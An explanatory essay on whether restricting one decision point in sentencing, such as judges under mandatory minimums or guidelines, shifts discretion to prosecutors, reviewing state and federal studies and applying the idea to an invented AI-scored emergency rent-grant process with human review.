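# Does constraining one decision point simply shift discretion elsewhere in AI oversight?

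## What does it mean to say that discretion moves?

Officials who apply rules can usually choose between several outcomes that the rules permit, and lawyers call this freedom discretion. A judge who may impose anything from probation to ten years in prison has a lot of it. From the 1970s onward, American legislators tried to reduce judges' discretion in sentencing, largely because two people guilty of the same crime could get very different sentences in neighbouring courtrooms. Critics replied that prosecutors would now make the same choices when they decided what to charge and what deal to offer. Their claim that discretion removed at one point reappears at another is called the hydraulic thesis, and the movement is called displacement. The same worry now arises over AI. When a government or company restricts one stage of an AI-assisted decision, the people or software at the other stages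 can still change the result.

### One robbery, from arrest to release

In the 1950s, Michigan law set a substantial mandatory minimum sentence for armed robbery, so judges could not give a shorter sentence to anyone convicted of it. Suppose a man in Detroit robs a passer-by with a revolver and the police find him.

The police are the first people who can change what happens to a man who robs someone at gunpoint. They decide whether to arrest him and how hard to look for the gun. The prosecutor then chooses between charging armed robbery, which carries a mandatory minimum sentence, and charging the same act as unarmed robbery, which doesn't. The defendant has some power at the plea stage because he can insist on a trial that will take the prosecutor's office days of work. To avoid that, the prosecutor can offer him the lesser charge. If he accepts, the judge can choose any sentence within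 the range for unarmed robbery, and the minimum that legislators set for armed robbery no longer applies. If he goes to prison, the parole board decides when he leaves.

This was ordinary practice. Norval Morris, dean of the University of Chicago's law school, described it in his keynote address to a 1977 conference at Berkeley, printed in the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *Determinate Sentencing* (1978). He quoted an article reporting that gun robberies ended in pleas to unarmed robbery so regularly that the Michigan Parole Board would often begin an interview by noting the prisoner's conviction for unarmed robbery and then ask, "What caliber of gun did you use?", to which the prisoner would answer, without a smile, that it was a .38.

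Each stage in this story is a decision point, where someone or something can change the outcome. The encyclopedia entry *Sentencing*, on the allocation of authority, defines the outcome as everything the offender undergoes until the legal system no longer has control over him, which in some states could be a small fraction of the term the judge announced. Michigan's legislators had removed one choice at one decision point, the judge's choice to go below the floor.

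The Detroit prosecutors used charge bargaining, in which they reduced or dropped charges in return for a guilty plea. Albert Alschuler, a law professor who wrote about plea bargaining for decades, describes the other main kinds in his encyclopedia entry *Guilty Plea*. In sentence bargaining the prosecutor agrees to recommend a particular sentence, or the judge offers one directly. In fact bargaining the prosecutor agrees not to dispute the defendant's version of events, or not to tell the court about an aggravating fact such as a gun, so that a different sentence range applies.

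The choice of charge can matter more than any later decision in a case. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a prosecutor offered to recommend five years if the defendant pleaded guilty to forging an $88 cheque. When he refused, the prosecutor re-indicted him as a habitual offender. He lost at trial and received a life term, which the US Supreme Court upheld. Because the life term was mandatory, the prosecutor, rather than the sentencing judge, chose between five years and life by filing the second indictment.

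Sentencing guidelines constrain judges less rigidly than mandatory minimums do. They set a sentence range based on the offence and the offender's criminal record, usually on a grid. Presumptive guidelines bind judges unless they give reasons for departing from the range, while voluntary guidelines are only advisory.

### The hydraulic thesis

In their 1958 article *Sentencing Structure*, Ohlin and Remington worked out much of the mechanism before the reforms began. Police, prosecutors and courts have limited staff and money, so they can deal with most serious offenders only if most defendants plead guilty. Defendants do so when they expect to gain by it. A judge with discretion can reward a guilty plea with a lighter sentence, so defendants will plead to the charge as filed. If legislators take away that discretion, the courts need guilty pleas as much as before, so prosecutors come under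 pressure to reduce charges. Ohlin and Remington called such adjustments "accommodative responses". They expected trial judges to go along because guilty pleas relieve congestion in their courts.

Twenty years later Alschuler (1978), in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power*, used this kind of reasoning to criticise the new sentencing laws. The paper, which he had given at the Berkeley conference, centres on a thought experiment about a criminal code with one fixed sentence for every offence. Judges and parole boards have no choice left, but prosecutors can still swap one charge for another. Under the older system, a judge who received a reduced charge could still choose the sentence. Under the imagined code the charge determines the sentence, so bargaining over the charge means bargaining over the sentence, and the prosecutor can tell the defendant exactly how many years a trial would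 add. Alschuler expected the old disparities to survive, with the power to produce them now held entirely by prosecutors. Judges had been able to give mercy, but he wrote that under the new arrangement "mercy would only be sold", because defendants would have to give up their right to a trial to get it.

Alschuler drew a current example from California. Until the state's reform of 1976, a board called the Adult Authority decided how long prisoners served, under statutory maximums that reached life for robbery and for burglary of a dwelling. Defence lawyers saw little point in bargaining over charges for a client who was bound for prison anyway, because the board considered what he had done and not just what he was convicted of. A San Francisco lawyer told Alschuler that a prosecutor might dismiss every charge but one and the board would still want to hear "all about the ten robberies". The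 reform ended the board's power over the length of sentences. It gave prosecutors no new legal power, but the charge they settled on would now largely fix the term, since no later official could correct for it.

Alschuler thought prosecutors' discretion had all the faults of judges' discretion and several more. In his view, prosecutors exercise it less openly, with less information and usually less experience, and they often use it to get convictions that they could not win at trial. Friendships with defence lawyers and the wish to avoid preparing a case also affect their decisions. The procedures differ too. A judge passes sentence in open court. Under California's statute, the judge has to put reasons on the record for choosing anything but the middle term, and a higher court can review the choice, if only for abuse of discretion. A deal over the charge normally involves no public hearing,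 no written reasons and no appeal on whether the concession was fair. The entry *Sentencing* describes the choices that prosecution and defence make under mandatory penalties as "effectively unreviewable".

Sheldon Messinger and Phillip Johnson, two Berkeley law professors, added in the same National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice volume that discretion would be less visible once it moved. The Adult Authority had been a single body, so prisoners and reformers knew whom to attack. Decisions scattered among local prosecutors and judges would be harder to attack.

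Lowell Jensen, the district attorney of Alameda County, said at Berkeley that many prosecutors had backed the California statute precisely because it would increase their discretion, and he thought the increase desirable. Morris agreed with Alschuler that bargaining could frustrate the reforms but saw no reason to delay them until bargaining was under control. Alschuler himself allowed that a law that fixes sentences may weaken prosecutors if it also lowers those sentences, because a prosecutor who can threaten three years has less to bargain with than one who can threaten twenty-five. An armed robber in California had faced a possible life term, but under the new statute he faced at most five years if he hurt nobody and did not fire.

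McCoy (1985), in *Determinate Sentencing, Plea Bargaining Bans, and Hydraulic Discretion in California*, likened criminal justice to a set of hydraulic brakes, in which fluid pressed down at one point bulges out at another. She called the comparison "often-invoked", so it was already in use. The passage that Vance and Oleson (2014), in *Displaced Discretion*, quote from her also makes a very strong claim, that discretion "can never be extinguished". McCoy and Tillman (1986), in *Controlling Felony Plea Bargaining in California*, used pipes and valves instead. When one valve is closed, pressure builds until discretion comes out at another decision point.

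These versions differ in strength. Alschuler wrote that suppressing an injustice at one point "may" cause a comparable one elsewhere, a prediction that could be wrong in a given place. The brake metaphor implies that the total amount of discretion never changes, and Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, accordingly gives "zero-sum" as another name for the effect. Whether discretion stays constant, as the volume of brake fluid does, is an empirical question, and the metaphor is not evidence either way.

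### Four results of a constraint, and three things that can move

A rule that closes off a choice may remove discretion without moving it elsewhere. Alschuler proposed a design meant to do this, in which legislators would write the discount for a guilty plea into the statute, just as they write in an extra year for carrying a gun, and would forbid prosecutors to offer anything more. Two defendants who pleaded guilty to the same offence would then get the same reduction, whatever the prosecutor thought of their lawyers. Legislators would still choose the size of the discount, but they would do so once and for everybody. The entry *Sentencing* counts that kind of rule-making as discretion too, which helps in mapping who has influence over punishment. But it would also make the hydraulic thesis true by definition, because someone has to write every rule. For the thesis to be testable, discretion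 has to mean the choice that the finished rules leave to the people who apply them.

In Detroit, the power to spare an armed robber the mandatory minimum sentence moved from judges to prosecutors. Discretion can also stay with the same people and change form. If a chief prosecutor forbids the staff to drop charges, an assistant can still bargain by recommending a light sentence or leaving the gun out of the agreed facts. Anyone who counted only dropped charges would wrongly conclude that bargaining had stopped.

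Some constraints limit hardly anyone. Delaware's guidelines are voluntary, and its trial judges may impose any sentence that the criminal code allows, with almost no review on appeal. Pennsylvania's guidelines in the early 1990s recommended anything from three to ten years for third-degree murder, according to a companion encyclopedia entry on guidelines, also titled *Sentencing*. Miethe points out that many states based their guidelines on the average of past sentences and then made them optional. Judges under such guidelines can sentence as they did before, so there is little discretion to shift to prosecutors. Finding no displacement in one of these states would be weak evidence against the thesis.

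People who say that discretion has moved may mean the power to choose or the disparity that power produces, and Miethe distinguishes the two. Prosecutors could gain power but use it evenly, constrained by the rules of evidence and their daily dealings with judges and public defenders. The reform would then still have achieved its aim of treating like cases alike. Disparity can also grow while the overall rate of bargaining stays flat, if prosecutors begin to favour some kinds of defendant over others. So when Miethe tested the thesis, he focused less on the number of bargains than on whether a defendant's race, sex, job or marital status had come to count for more in them.

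The work of checking decisions can also move, or it can stop. Morris observed that courts in Chicago sentenced less severely than courts in the rest of Illinois for the same crimes, and that the state parole board set release dates to narrow the gap. If legislators abolish such a board, whoever now fixes the term gains its power over release but does not automatically take on its work of comparing counties. An appeal court or a sentencing commission might do this, but somebody has to assign and fund the work.

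### The same stages in an AI-assisted decision

An invented case shows how these terms apply to AI. A city has money for 400 emergency rent grants and receives several thousand applications. The council's written policy is that grants go to households "at serious risk of losing their home". A contractor trains a model to score each application from 0 to 100. The city's old records don't include a measure of "serious risk", so the contractor has to choose a proxy and picks a court eviction order within six months of applying. Tenants who tend to leave before the landlord goes to court will now score low, though nobody on the council decided that they should.

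A manager at the housing office sets the threshold at 70 because about 400 applicants score above it. The city also requires human review, meaning a person must check or approve what the system proposes, so a caseworker looks at each result and may override it with a written note. Rejected applicants can appeal to a panel, which sees their file and score.

One tenant is two months behind on the rent, and her landlord has threatened to change the locks but has not gone to court. She scores 66. Five decisions affect whether she gets the money: the wording of the policy, the contractor's choice of an eviction order, the manager's threshold of 70, the caseworker's review and the panel's ruling. The contractor's choice is somewhat like the definition of an offence, since it settles which facts will count. The threshold resembles a statutory trigger, because the result is very different on either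 side of one number. The caseworker has roughly the role that the judge had.

Suppose auditors now find that some caseworkers override far more often than others, and the council bans overrides. The tenant may simply lose the grant, in which case the ban has removed the choice. Or the caseworker, who also types in the applications, may record the landlord's threat as a formal notice to leave, which raises the tenant's score to 73. This is close to fact bargaining, but without any negotiation. The manager might lower the threshold to 65 for the winter, or the appeal panel might start granting the cases that caseworkers used to approve by override. If the ban has a loophole for "data corrections", caseworkers may continue to override under that label. The auditors also lose the written notes in which caseworkers explained their overrides. Whichever of these happens, the override log will show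 zero, much as the Detroit court files showed unarmed robberies.

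## What happened when US states restricted judges' sentencing?

Most researchers who credited sentencing guidelines with reducing disparity used records that began at conviction. Vance and Oleson point out that such records can't show whether prosecutors had already treated people differently. In Detroit, conviction records would have listed many gunmen as unarmed robbers. Testing the hydraulic thesis also requires the original charges, which are hard to obtain, so only a few researchers have tried.

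In Indiana, plea bargaining rose from 62.4% of cases under the old indeterminate sentences to 78.4% under the fixed sentences that replaced them, according to figures that Vance and Oleson take from a 1983 study by Hewitt and Clear. That looks like displacement, but bargaining can increase for other reasons. For example, Miethe notes that when crime goes up, prosecutors may make more deals to relieve caseload pressure, whatever the sentencing law.

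### Minnesota's strict guidelines

Miethe tested the thesis in Minnesota, where it seemed most likely to hold. The state's sentencing guidelines took effect on May 1, 1980. According to Frase, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, it was the first jurisdiction to impose statewide controls on both whether offenders went to prison and for how long. Judges had to derive the presumptive sentence from the severity of the conviction offence and the offender's criminal record, and the permitted range around it was fairly narrow. Prosecutors, however, had no statewide rules on charging or plea deals, and only 9% of counties had their own formal bargaining policy.

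Miethe used samples of convicted felons that the state's guidelines commission had already drawn. He took the cases from eight counties that together handled more than 60% of the state's felony cases, including the counties of Minneapolis and St Paul. He had 1,273 felons from fiscal year 1978, 1,369 from roughly the first eighteen months under the guidelines and 1,738 from the following year. The table gives the share of them who received each kind of plea concession, and the average severity of the charge prosecutors first filed.

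| | 1978 | May 1980 to Oct 1981 | Oct 1981 to Sept 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge dismissed | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| Charge reduced | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Sentence concession | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any of these | 76% | 65% | 75% |
| Severity of initial charge (1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |

Only dismissals were higher at the end than at the start. Sentence concessions fell partly because the guidelines now prescribed prison for about one felon in five and largely fixed the term, leaving little to concede in those cases. The average severity of the initial charge barely changed, although prosecutors could have started filing heavier charges to have something to bargain away.

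Miethe also looked for steering where it would make the most difference. Minnesota's grid has a line that separates presumptive prison sentences from "stayed" ones, which keep the offender out of prison. A one-point reduction is enough to move a defendant just on the prison side across the line. In 1978, before the line existed, defendants who would have fallen just on the prison side were 8 percentage points more likely than similar defendants elsewhere on the grid to have a charge reduced. Under the guidelines, Miethe could no longer detect a difference. The commission's own evaluation had found more charge reductions near the line, but it lacked his controls for other features of the case.

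To see who got the deals, Miethe built regression models that predicted the initial charge and each type of concession from the offence, the county, the criminal record and the defendant's personal characteristics, then tested whether the models differed between periods. The models of the initial charge didn't differ significantly, but the models of concessions did, mostly in the effects of the offence and the county. By the last period, unemployed felons were 11 points less likely than employed ones to get a sentence concession, whereas unemployment had made no detectable difference before. But in 1978, felons who were male, non-white, single and unemployed had been 17 or 18 points less likely to get a sentence concession than the separate effects of those characteristics would predict, and this extra penalty disappeared under the guidelines. Miethe concluded that displacement "is not inevitable".

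Miethe's results suggest that bargaining in St Paul moved from sentences, which the guidelines had begun to control, to charges, which they did not. This shift deserves more weight than he gave it. In 1978, felons in Ramsey County, which contains St Paul, were about 14 points more likely than those in the six counties outside the two big cities to have a charge dismissed, and about 14 points more likely to get a sentence concession. By the last period, they were 37 points more likely to have a charge dismissed but 54 points *less* likely to get a sentence concession. Changes in the six comparison counties may account for some of this, and in Minneapolis both kinds of concession became relatively less common. Still, the eight-county averages hide what looks like a large change in the form of bargaining in St Paul. When Miethe analysed the two urban counties separately, he found no sign that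 this change had made social disparities worse.

Miethe offers, but did not test, several possible explanations for why prosecutors across the state did not make more use of the power the guidelines seemed to give them. The rules of evidence and working relationships in the courthouse may have limited them. Prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers may also have shared a sense of what a given crime deserved, which the new grid did not change. Prosecutors' offices in the large metropolitan counties had adopted at least informal policies on charging and bargaining at around the time the guidelines arrived, and these may have restrained them too. Finally, prosecutors may have held back because they saw the rules for judges as a first step and expected rules for prosecutors next. If so, their restraint might have weakened once no such rules came.

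His data stop in September 1982, which is too early to tell. Wooldredge, Griffin and Rauschenberg (2005), in *(Un)anticipated Effects of Sentencing Reform on the Disparate Treatment of Defendants*, describe a longer analysis of Minnesota by Stolzenberg and D'Alessio (1994). It found that personal characteristics had little influence on sentences just after the reform but seemed to regain some influence over time. This finding concerns sentences, not bargains, but it is a reason not to assume that the results from the first two years lasted.

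The more serious weakness is that Miethe's samples contain only convicted felons. They omit anyone whose case the prosecutor dropped, or who was charged with a felony but allowed to plead to a misdemeanour, and these are among the largest concessions a prosecutor can make. Miethe also acknowledged two changes that probably gave prosecutors more bargaining power and that his models could not isolate. Minnesota had raised the mandatory minimum for using a dangerous weapon, and each incident that ended in conviction now added to an offender's criminal history score. A prosecutor could therefore threaten a longer sentence by alleging more incidents. The average number alleged did rise, from 1.6 to 1.9 per felon, though Miethe found that it had no greater influence on who received a concession.

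### How often prosecutors bargain, and what a bargain is worth

Miethe counted bargains. A count misses something important, which a small invented example can show.

Suppose prosecutors in a county charge 100 people a year with burglary and let 40 of them plead guilty to theft. The judges read the police reports, so they know which people convicted of theft actually committed burglary. They sentence people convicted of burglary to an average of 20 months and burglars convicted of theft to an average of 18, so a reduced charge shortens the sentence by two months. Then the state adopts guidelines that tie the sentence to the conviction offence, with 24 months for burglary and 6 for theft. The prosecutors now reduce only 20 charges a year.

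| | Charges reduced | Months saved by each | Total months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidelines | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| After guidelines | 20 | 18 | 360 |

The number of bargains fell by half, but each one now takes nine times as many months off a sentence, so prosecutors' decisions take more than four times as many months off the county's sentences as before. A count of bargains alone would not show this increase. Prosecutors gained this influence without doing anything, because judges could no longer look behind the charge. Alschuler had feared this would happen in California.

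The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. If legislators now cut the sentence for burglary to 8 months, prosecutors could reduce 60 charges a year and save defendants only 120 months in total. Neither measure shows which defendants get the deals.

In Minnesota, charge reductions fell from 13 to 8 per 100 felons. If each reduction took more than about 1.6 times as many months off a sentence as before, their combined effect on sentences still grew. That is plausible because the guidelines let judges consider only two things, one of which was the conviction offence, but Miethe did not estimate it.

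### Washington and Maryland compared

In *Measuring and Explaining Charge Bargaining*, Piehl and Bushway (2007) estimated the value of charge bargains to compare Washington, which had presumptive guidelines, with Maryland, where guidelines were voluntary. Nobody can observe the sentence a defendant would have received without the deal, so they estimated it. Using data on people who had pleaded guilty, they fitted a model that predicts sentence length from the conviction offence, the criminal record and a few other facts. They then ran each person through the model again, replacing the conviction offence with the original charge. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated value of the bargain.

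This works only if people who bargained are otherwise similar to people convicted of the original charge, and often they won't be. For example, a prosecutor may reduce a robbery charge because the witness has become unsure. The model will then count the whole difference in sentence as leniency, even though the defendant might otherwise have been acquitted.

The data covered 497 felony cases from May 1998 that ended in guilty pleas. The Washington cases came from King County, which contains Seattle, and the Maryland cases came from Baltimore City and one suburban county. Over 30% of the Maryland defendants pleaded down from a felony to a misdemeanour, about twice the rate in King County. Yet Piehl and Bushway concluded that bargaining affected sentences more in Washington than in Maryland, which is what we would expect if strict guidelines move discretion to prosecutors.

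That conclusion depends on an adjustment. Before making it, Piehl and Bushway estimated that charge bargaining cut the average sentence by 22.2% in Maryland and 10.8% in King County, so Maryland had the higher value as well as the higher rate. But King County defendants tended to face lighter sentences, often probation or a short jail term, which a bargain can't reduce by much. They therefore compared what each place's sentencing pattern would do to the same group of people.

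| Estimated cut in average sentence | Maryland's sentencing pattern | King County's sentencing pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to Maryland defendants | 22.2% | 53.9% |
| Applied to King County defendants | 8.5% | 10.8% |

In each row, the percentage is larger under King County's pattern. The adjustment is sensible because without it the comparison would partly reflect differences between Baltimore's crimes and Seattle's. But the most striking figure, 53.9%, is a projection from about 257 King County cases onto a population with more serious charges. For the King County defendants, the percentage gap is small, and the figure in months is higher under Maryland's pattern (1.17) than under King County's (0.92). This is suggestive evidence that bargains are worth more under strict guidelines, but it is weaker than the published abstract makes it sound.

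This comparison also includes no data from before the guidelines. Washington and Maryland differ in much besides their guidelines, as Piehl and Bushway acknowledge, and Seattle's prosecutors may have been powerful long before Washington adopted its guidelines. Piehl and Bushway separately cite figures from Washington's sentencing commission, which show that the most serious offence types fell from 12.4% of cases before the guidelines to 7.4% afterwards, while convictions that carried no presumption of imprisonment increased. Prosecutors there do appear to have changed what people were convicted of, but the figures don't establish that they gained power over judges.

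Piehl and Bushway made one tentative attempt to see who received the deals. They predicted pleas to a misdemeanour from legally relevant facts alone, then added race, sex and age. The additions raised the share of variation explained from about 3% to 8% in King County and from 4% to 5% in Maryland. Personal characteristics therefore seemed to matter more to bargaining under King County's stricter system, but more than nine-tenths of the variation remained unexplained in both places.

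### One court, measured both ways

The District of Columbia adopted voluntary guidelines in June 2004, and researchers have since applied both measures to its Superior Court. For a 2009 dissertation covering 881 felony convictions, Vance had to collect the prosecutors' charges by hand, case by case. In their 2014 article, Vance and Oleson counted reduced and dropped charges and measured how many severity levels a charge fell between filing and conviction. They found modest changes after the guidelines, most of them not statistically significant.

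Vance, Bushway and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, then estimated how much charge bargaining shortened sentences, using 266 sentences from before the guidelines and 263 from after. The rate of charge bargaining had not changed, but the estimated reduction in sentence length grew from 30.3% before the guidelines to 35.9% after. They present this as a modest shift of discretion to prosecutors that counting bargains would not reveal.

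The increase is small enough to be chance. According to the 2019 article's own test, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in four if nothing had changed. The analysis also had to leave out cases with more than one conviction. It had to leave out drug cases too, because the District's drug grid has only three severity levels and charges hardly ever moved between them. So the article shows clearly that the two measures can differ, but it is only weak evidence that discretion moved in the District.

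The guidelines didn't take much discretion away from judges either. Nearly 88% of sentences fell within the recommended ranges, but the ranges were wide. For an armed robber with little or no record, any sentence from 36 to 84 months complied.

Lawyers in the District said the guidelines had a different effect, making the sentence for each charge easier to predict and deals therefore easier to negotiate. The share of cases that went to a grand jury fell significantly, perhaps because the two sides were settling sooner. The guidelines may have changed how quickly people bargained without changing how often.

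### Ohio's looser reform

Ohio's Senate Bill 2, in force from July 1996, steers judges with presumptions for or against prison, lists of factors to consider and required findings. It has no sentencing grid and leaves judges fairly broad ranges. The Ohio researchers sampled people *indicted* for a felony in 24 counties, including those whose charges prosecutors later dropped. This avoids much of the weakness in Miethe's samples, although it still misses cases in which prosecutors never sought an indictment. The researchers compared people indicted in the year before the reform with people indicted in 1997, skipping the first six months to give courts time to learn the new rules.

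*The Impact of Ohio's Senate Bill 2 on Sentencing Disparities* (Wooldredge, Rauschenberg and colleagues, 2002), the project's first report, compared the two groups and found no substantive change in the share of cases dropped, the share ending in conviction or the size of charge reductions. The proportion of convicted people who went to prison fell from 44% to 38%, while the two lowest felony levels grew from 43% of convictions to 54%. The same law had reclassified many offences downward, which may explain the whole drop in imprisonment without prosecutors having moved people into lesser offences.

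Wooldredge and Griffin (2005), in *Displaced Discretion Under Ohio Sentencing Guidelines*, examined how prosecutors might have got round the new rules. Prosecutors could have indicted fewer people for first- and second-degree felonies, for which prison was presumed or required. They could also have dropped charges more often, made more plea agreements or reduced more charges to lesser ones. Only charge reductions became significantly more likely, and the increase was modest.

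Wooldredge and colleagues' other 2005 article came closer to measuring how plea agreements affected sentences. Before the reform, a plea agreement made no difference to whether a convicted defendant went to prison, but afterwards defendants with agreements were less likely to go. The analysis held the level of the conviction offence constant, so this advantage came on top of any reduction in the charge. Wooldredge and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have been using pleas to get around the guidelines. However, judges still imposed these sentences and had enough room under Ohio's law to refuse the deals, so some were presumably content with them.

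The reform had mixed effects on racial disparities. Before it, Black defendants received more serious convictions than comparable white defendants, and afterwards that difference disappeared. But among defendants who made plea agreements, Black defendants began to be convicted of more serious charges than white ones. Black defendants also became more likely than white ones to go to prison once convicted. Someone who looked only at the first result would conclude that the reform had made prosecution fairer.

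### Which findings conflict?

Miethe's estimates and Piehl and Bushway's could both be correct, although Piehl and Bushway wrote that the two sets conflict. Miethe counted concessions in Minnesota before and after a reform, while Piehl and Bushway estimated months of prison in two other states at a single point in time. Prosecutors under strict guidelines could have more influence over sentences even if they made no more deals than before. The two articles on the District are compatible for the same reason, even if the small increase in value is real.

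The counts of bargains conflict. Bargaining became more common in Indiana and charge reductions became more common in Ohio, but reductions became rarer in Minnesota and the rate stayed level in the District. The results also don't follow the strictness of the rules, although a simple hydraulic model would predict that they do. Minnesota constrained its judges much more tightly than Ohio did, yet charge reductions rose only in Ohio. The contrast between St Paul and Minneapolis suggests that local practice may matter more than the statute.

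None of these studies measured the value of plea bargains both before and after a strict reform. Miethe had cases from both periods but did not estimate what the bargains were worth. Piehl and Bushway did, but they had no cases from before the reforms. The only before-and-after estimate of value comes from the District of Columbia, where judges were free to ignore the guidelines.

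## What happened in the US federal courts?

Under guidelines like Minnesota's, a prosecutor who changed the charge usually changed the sentence too, because judges had to start from the conviction offence. The federal guidelines included a rule meant to prevent this. They bound judges from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory, so researchers can also use the federal courts to test what happens when judges regain discretion.

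In 1984, Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write sentencing guidelines, citing studies that had found wide disparities in sentences by race, sex, judge and district. Judges start from the crime of conviction and adjust for facts such as the quantity of drugs or the defendant's role in a group to reach an offence level from 1 to 43. This level and the defendant's criminal record determine a narrow sentencing range, such as eight to fourteen months. Until 2005, judges could depart from the range only for specified reasons. Congress also abolished federal parole, so no parole board could correct the sentence later.

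### Sentencing on actual conduct

Suppose a man sells cocaine five times and the prosecutor charges him with one sale. If the sentence depended on the charge alone, the prosecutor would spare him most of the punishment. Under the federal guidelines, the judge can count the cocaine from all five sales, as long as the sentence stays within the statutory range for the one sale he was convicted of. Lawyers call this real-offence sentencing. Members of the Commission's staff wrote in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* (2013) that the Commission chose it so that judges could adjust for charges that misrepresented what a defendant had done. California's Adult Authority had similarly asked a man convicted of one robbery about all ten.

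If the rule had worked as intended, dropping four of the five charges would have helped the defendant little, and limits on judges would have given prosecutors little extra power. But a judge can only sentence on actual conduct if somebody reports it. The great majority of federal defendants plead guilty, so witnesses usually don't describe the crime at a trial. The plea agreement normally includes a statement of facts that both sides accept, and the lawyers can negotiate what it says, which is known as fact bargaining. They can agree on a smaller quantity of drugs, or on one of the guidelines' adjustment factors, such as the defendant having played only a minor role. In the early years they could also agree to date the offence before November 1987, when the guidelines took effect.

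The Justice Department told prosecutors not to bargain over facts. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) reports that many researchers found them doing it anyway, including Ilene Nagel and Stephen Schulhofer in a 1992 study of three cities. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) reports that Schulhofer and Nagel later reviewed federal prosecutors' case files and found that prosecutors often manipulated charges to avoid sentences that seemed too harsh. So at least some of the evasion was merciful, and prosecutors were now doing what judges had done before the guidelines.

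Judges did not have to accept the agreed facts. A probation officer prepares a separate report on each offender, and the judge can rely on that report instead. But in a 1996 survey, only 8% of federal judges said they looked beyond the facts in plea agreements "somewhat or very frequently". A quarter said they never did, and the rest said they did infrequently. If the prosecutor and the defence both say that a dealer sold 400 grams, neither will help a judge who suspects it was 600.

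In the same survey, about three-quarters of district judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than anyone else, including the judge. Judges who had recently lost power might overstate this, but their answers fit the rise in guilty pleas, from 87% of federal convictions when the guidelines came in to 97% by 2004. Starr and Rehavi find it very plausible that prosecutors' greater leverage caused the rise, although much else changed in those years.

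The Commission's staff thought this account was unfair to judges and defence lawyers. They noted that in 2012 specific facts about the offence, which can include uncharged conduct, raised or lowered the guideline range in more than 60% of cases. Judges therefore used the real-offence rules often, but the figure doesn't show how many of those facts the two sides had agreed on beforehand.

The effect resembled that of California's reform. Starr and Rehavi note that the federal sentencing guidelines made each choice by prosecutors affect the sentence more, while hardly widening their discretion.

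### Same arrest, different charge

Sonja Starr, a law professor, and Marit Rehavi, an economist, wanted to know where in the process racial disparities arose. For their 2014 article, they joined records from the US Marshals, federal prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission to follow each case from arrest to sentence. Their main sample had 36,659 men, all US citizens, arrested in fiscal years 2006 to 2008 for violent, property, weapons or regulatory offences. Black men in this sample received an average of 65 months in prison and white men 38, counting those who got no prison time as zero.

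Most of that difference disappeared when Rehavi and Starr compared men with the same arrest offence, criminal history, age, education and federal district. A gap of about 9% remained, or nearly 13% in a broader sample that included drug cases. Because the men being compared had looked alike at arrest, the remaining gap seemed to arise between arrest and sentence.

Much of the unexplained gap between Black and white men's sentences seemed to come from the prosecutor's initial charging decision. Prosecutors charged 7.5% of the white men and an estimated 12.4% of comparable Black men with an offence that carried a mandatory minimum, so the odds were 1.75 times as high for Black men. When Rehavi and Starr added this decision to their model, the unexplained gap shrank by at least half. That is probably an underestimate of the reduction, because the charging records were often ambiguous and the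 researchers assumed no mandatory minimum whenever they were unsure. When they instead used the sentencing judge's record of whether a minimum applied, almost all of the gap disappeared.

Outside drug cases, a gun law contributed most to the disparity. Someone who carries a firearm during a violent crime or drug trafficking faces at least five extra years in prison, served after the sentence for the crime itself. Whether the law applies can be a matter of judgement, for example when the police find the gun in the boot of the defendant's car. Some prosecutors leave out the gun charge, which lawyers call "swallowing the gun". Starr and Rehavi repeat a story that a former US Attorney told the writer Michelle Alexander. An assistant wanted to drop the gun charge against a drug dealer, and explained that the man was "a good ol' boy" who had grown up on a farm, and that such men all had rifles.

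One story can't show what prosecutors generally do. Rehavi and Starr also do not claim to have proved discrimination, because prosecutors know things about a case that no database records. But the gap held up well when Rehavi and Starr tested other explanations. For instance, some defendants' criminal histories were missing, so the researchers assumed the worst possible record for every such Black defendant and the best possible one for every such white defendant. A gap of about 5% remained at the median.

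In 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told federal prosecutors to charge the most serious offence they could readily prove, and to get special approval before reducing a charge. Initial charges received no special supervision, and Rehavi and Starr suspect that nobody could enforce the instruction on them. In about 85% of their cases the main charge never changed after filing. Starr and Rehavi found no racial difference in how often prosecutors dropped mandatory-minimum charges during bargaining, the stage that supervisors controlled. The racial difference in these charges had arisen earlier, when an individual prosecutor chose the initial charge. This might mean that Ashcroft's approval rule shifted discretion to the start of the case, but nobody has compared the two stages before and after 2003.

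All of these cases also came after the guidelines had stopped binding judges. They show that prosecutors' choices were a large source of disparity in the late 2000s, but not that the guidelines had shifted that disparity from judges to prosecutors.

### What sentencing records leave out

Most research on federal sentencing had instead concluded that judges treated Black and white defendants differently. An invented example shows how the usual method can go wrong.

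Suppose two men of different races each burgle a post office, and the police find a gun in each man's car. One prosecutor charges only the burglary, and the guidelines recommend at least 24 months. The other adds the gun charge, which raises the recommended minimum to 84 months. The judge gives each man the recommended minimum. Researchers usually compare each sentence with the recommended one, so they would find no disparity, but a comparison that started from the arrests would show a gap of five years.

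The usual method can also make judges look biased when they are correcting someone else's bias. If prosecutors had charged the white man more harshly and the judge sentenced him below the recommended range to offset this, the researchers would report that the judge had favoured him.

Sentencing records also leave out everyone who never reached sentencing. If prosecutors pursue weaker or less serious cases against Black suspects than against white suspects, the Black defendants in the records will on average have done less than white defendants with the same charges.

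### Booker: the constraint comes off

In *United States v. Booker*, decided in January 2005, the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised the maximum sentence. The Court made the guidelines advisory rather than requiring juries to find those facts. Judges must still calculate and consider the recommended range, and they still sentence on actual conduct, but they can now go outside the range if the sentence is reasonable.

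Booker did the opposite of what the states had done, loosening binding sentencing guidelines instead of imposing them. If binding guidelines had shifted power to prosecutors, loosening them should have returned some of it to judges. But prosecutors might have tried to keep that power by using mandatory minimums more, since Booker left those binding.

Judges did use their new freedom. In the parts of the country that Starr and Rehavi studied, the share of sentences outside the guideline range immediately jumped from about 30% to about 40%. It then drifted down but never returned to its pre-Booker low.

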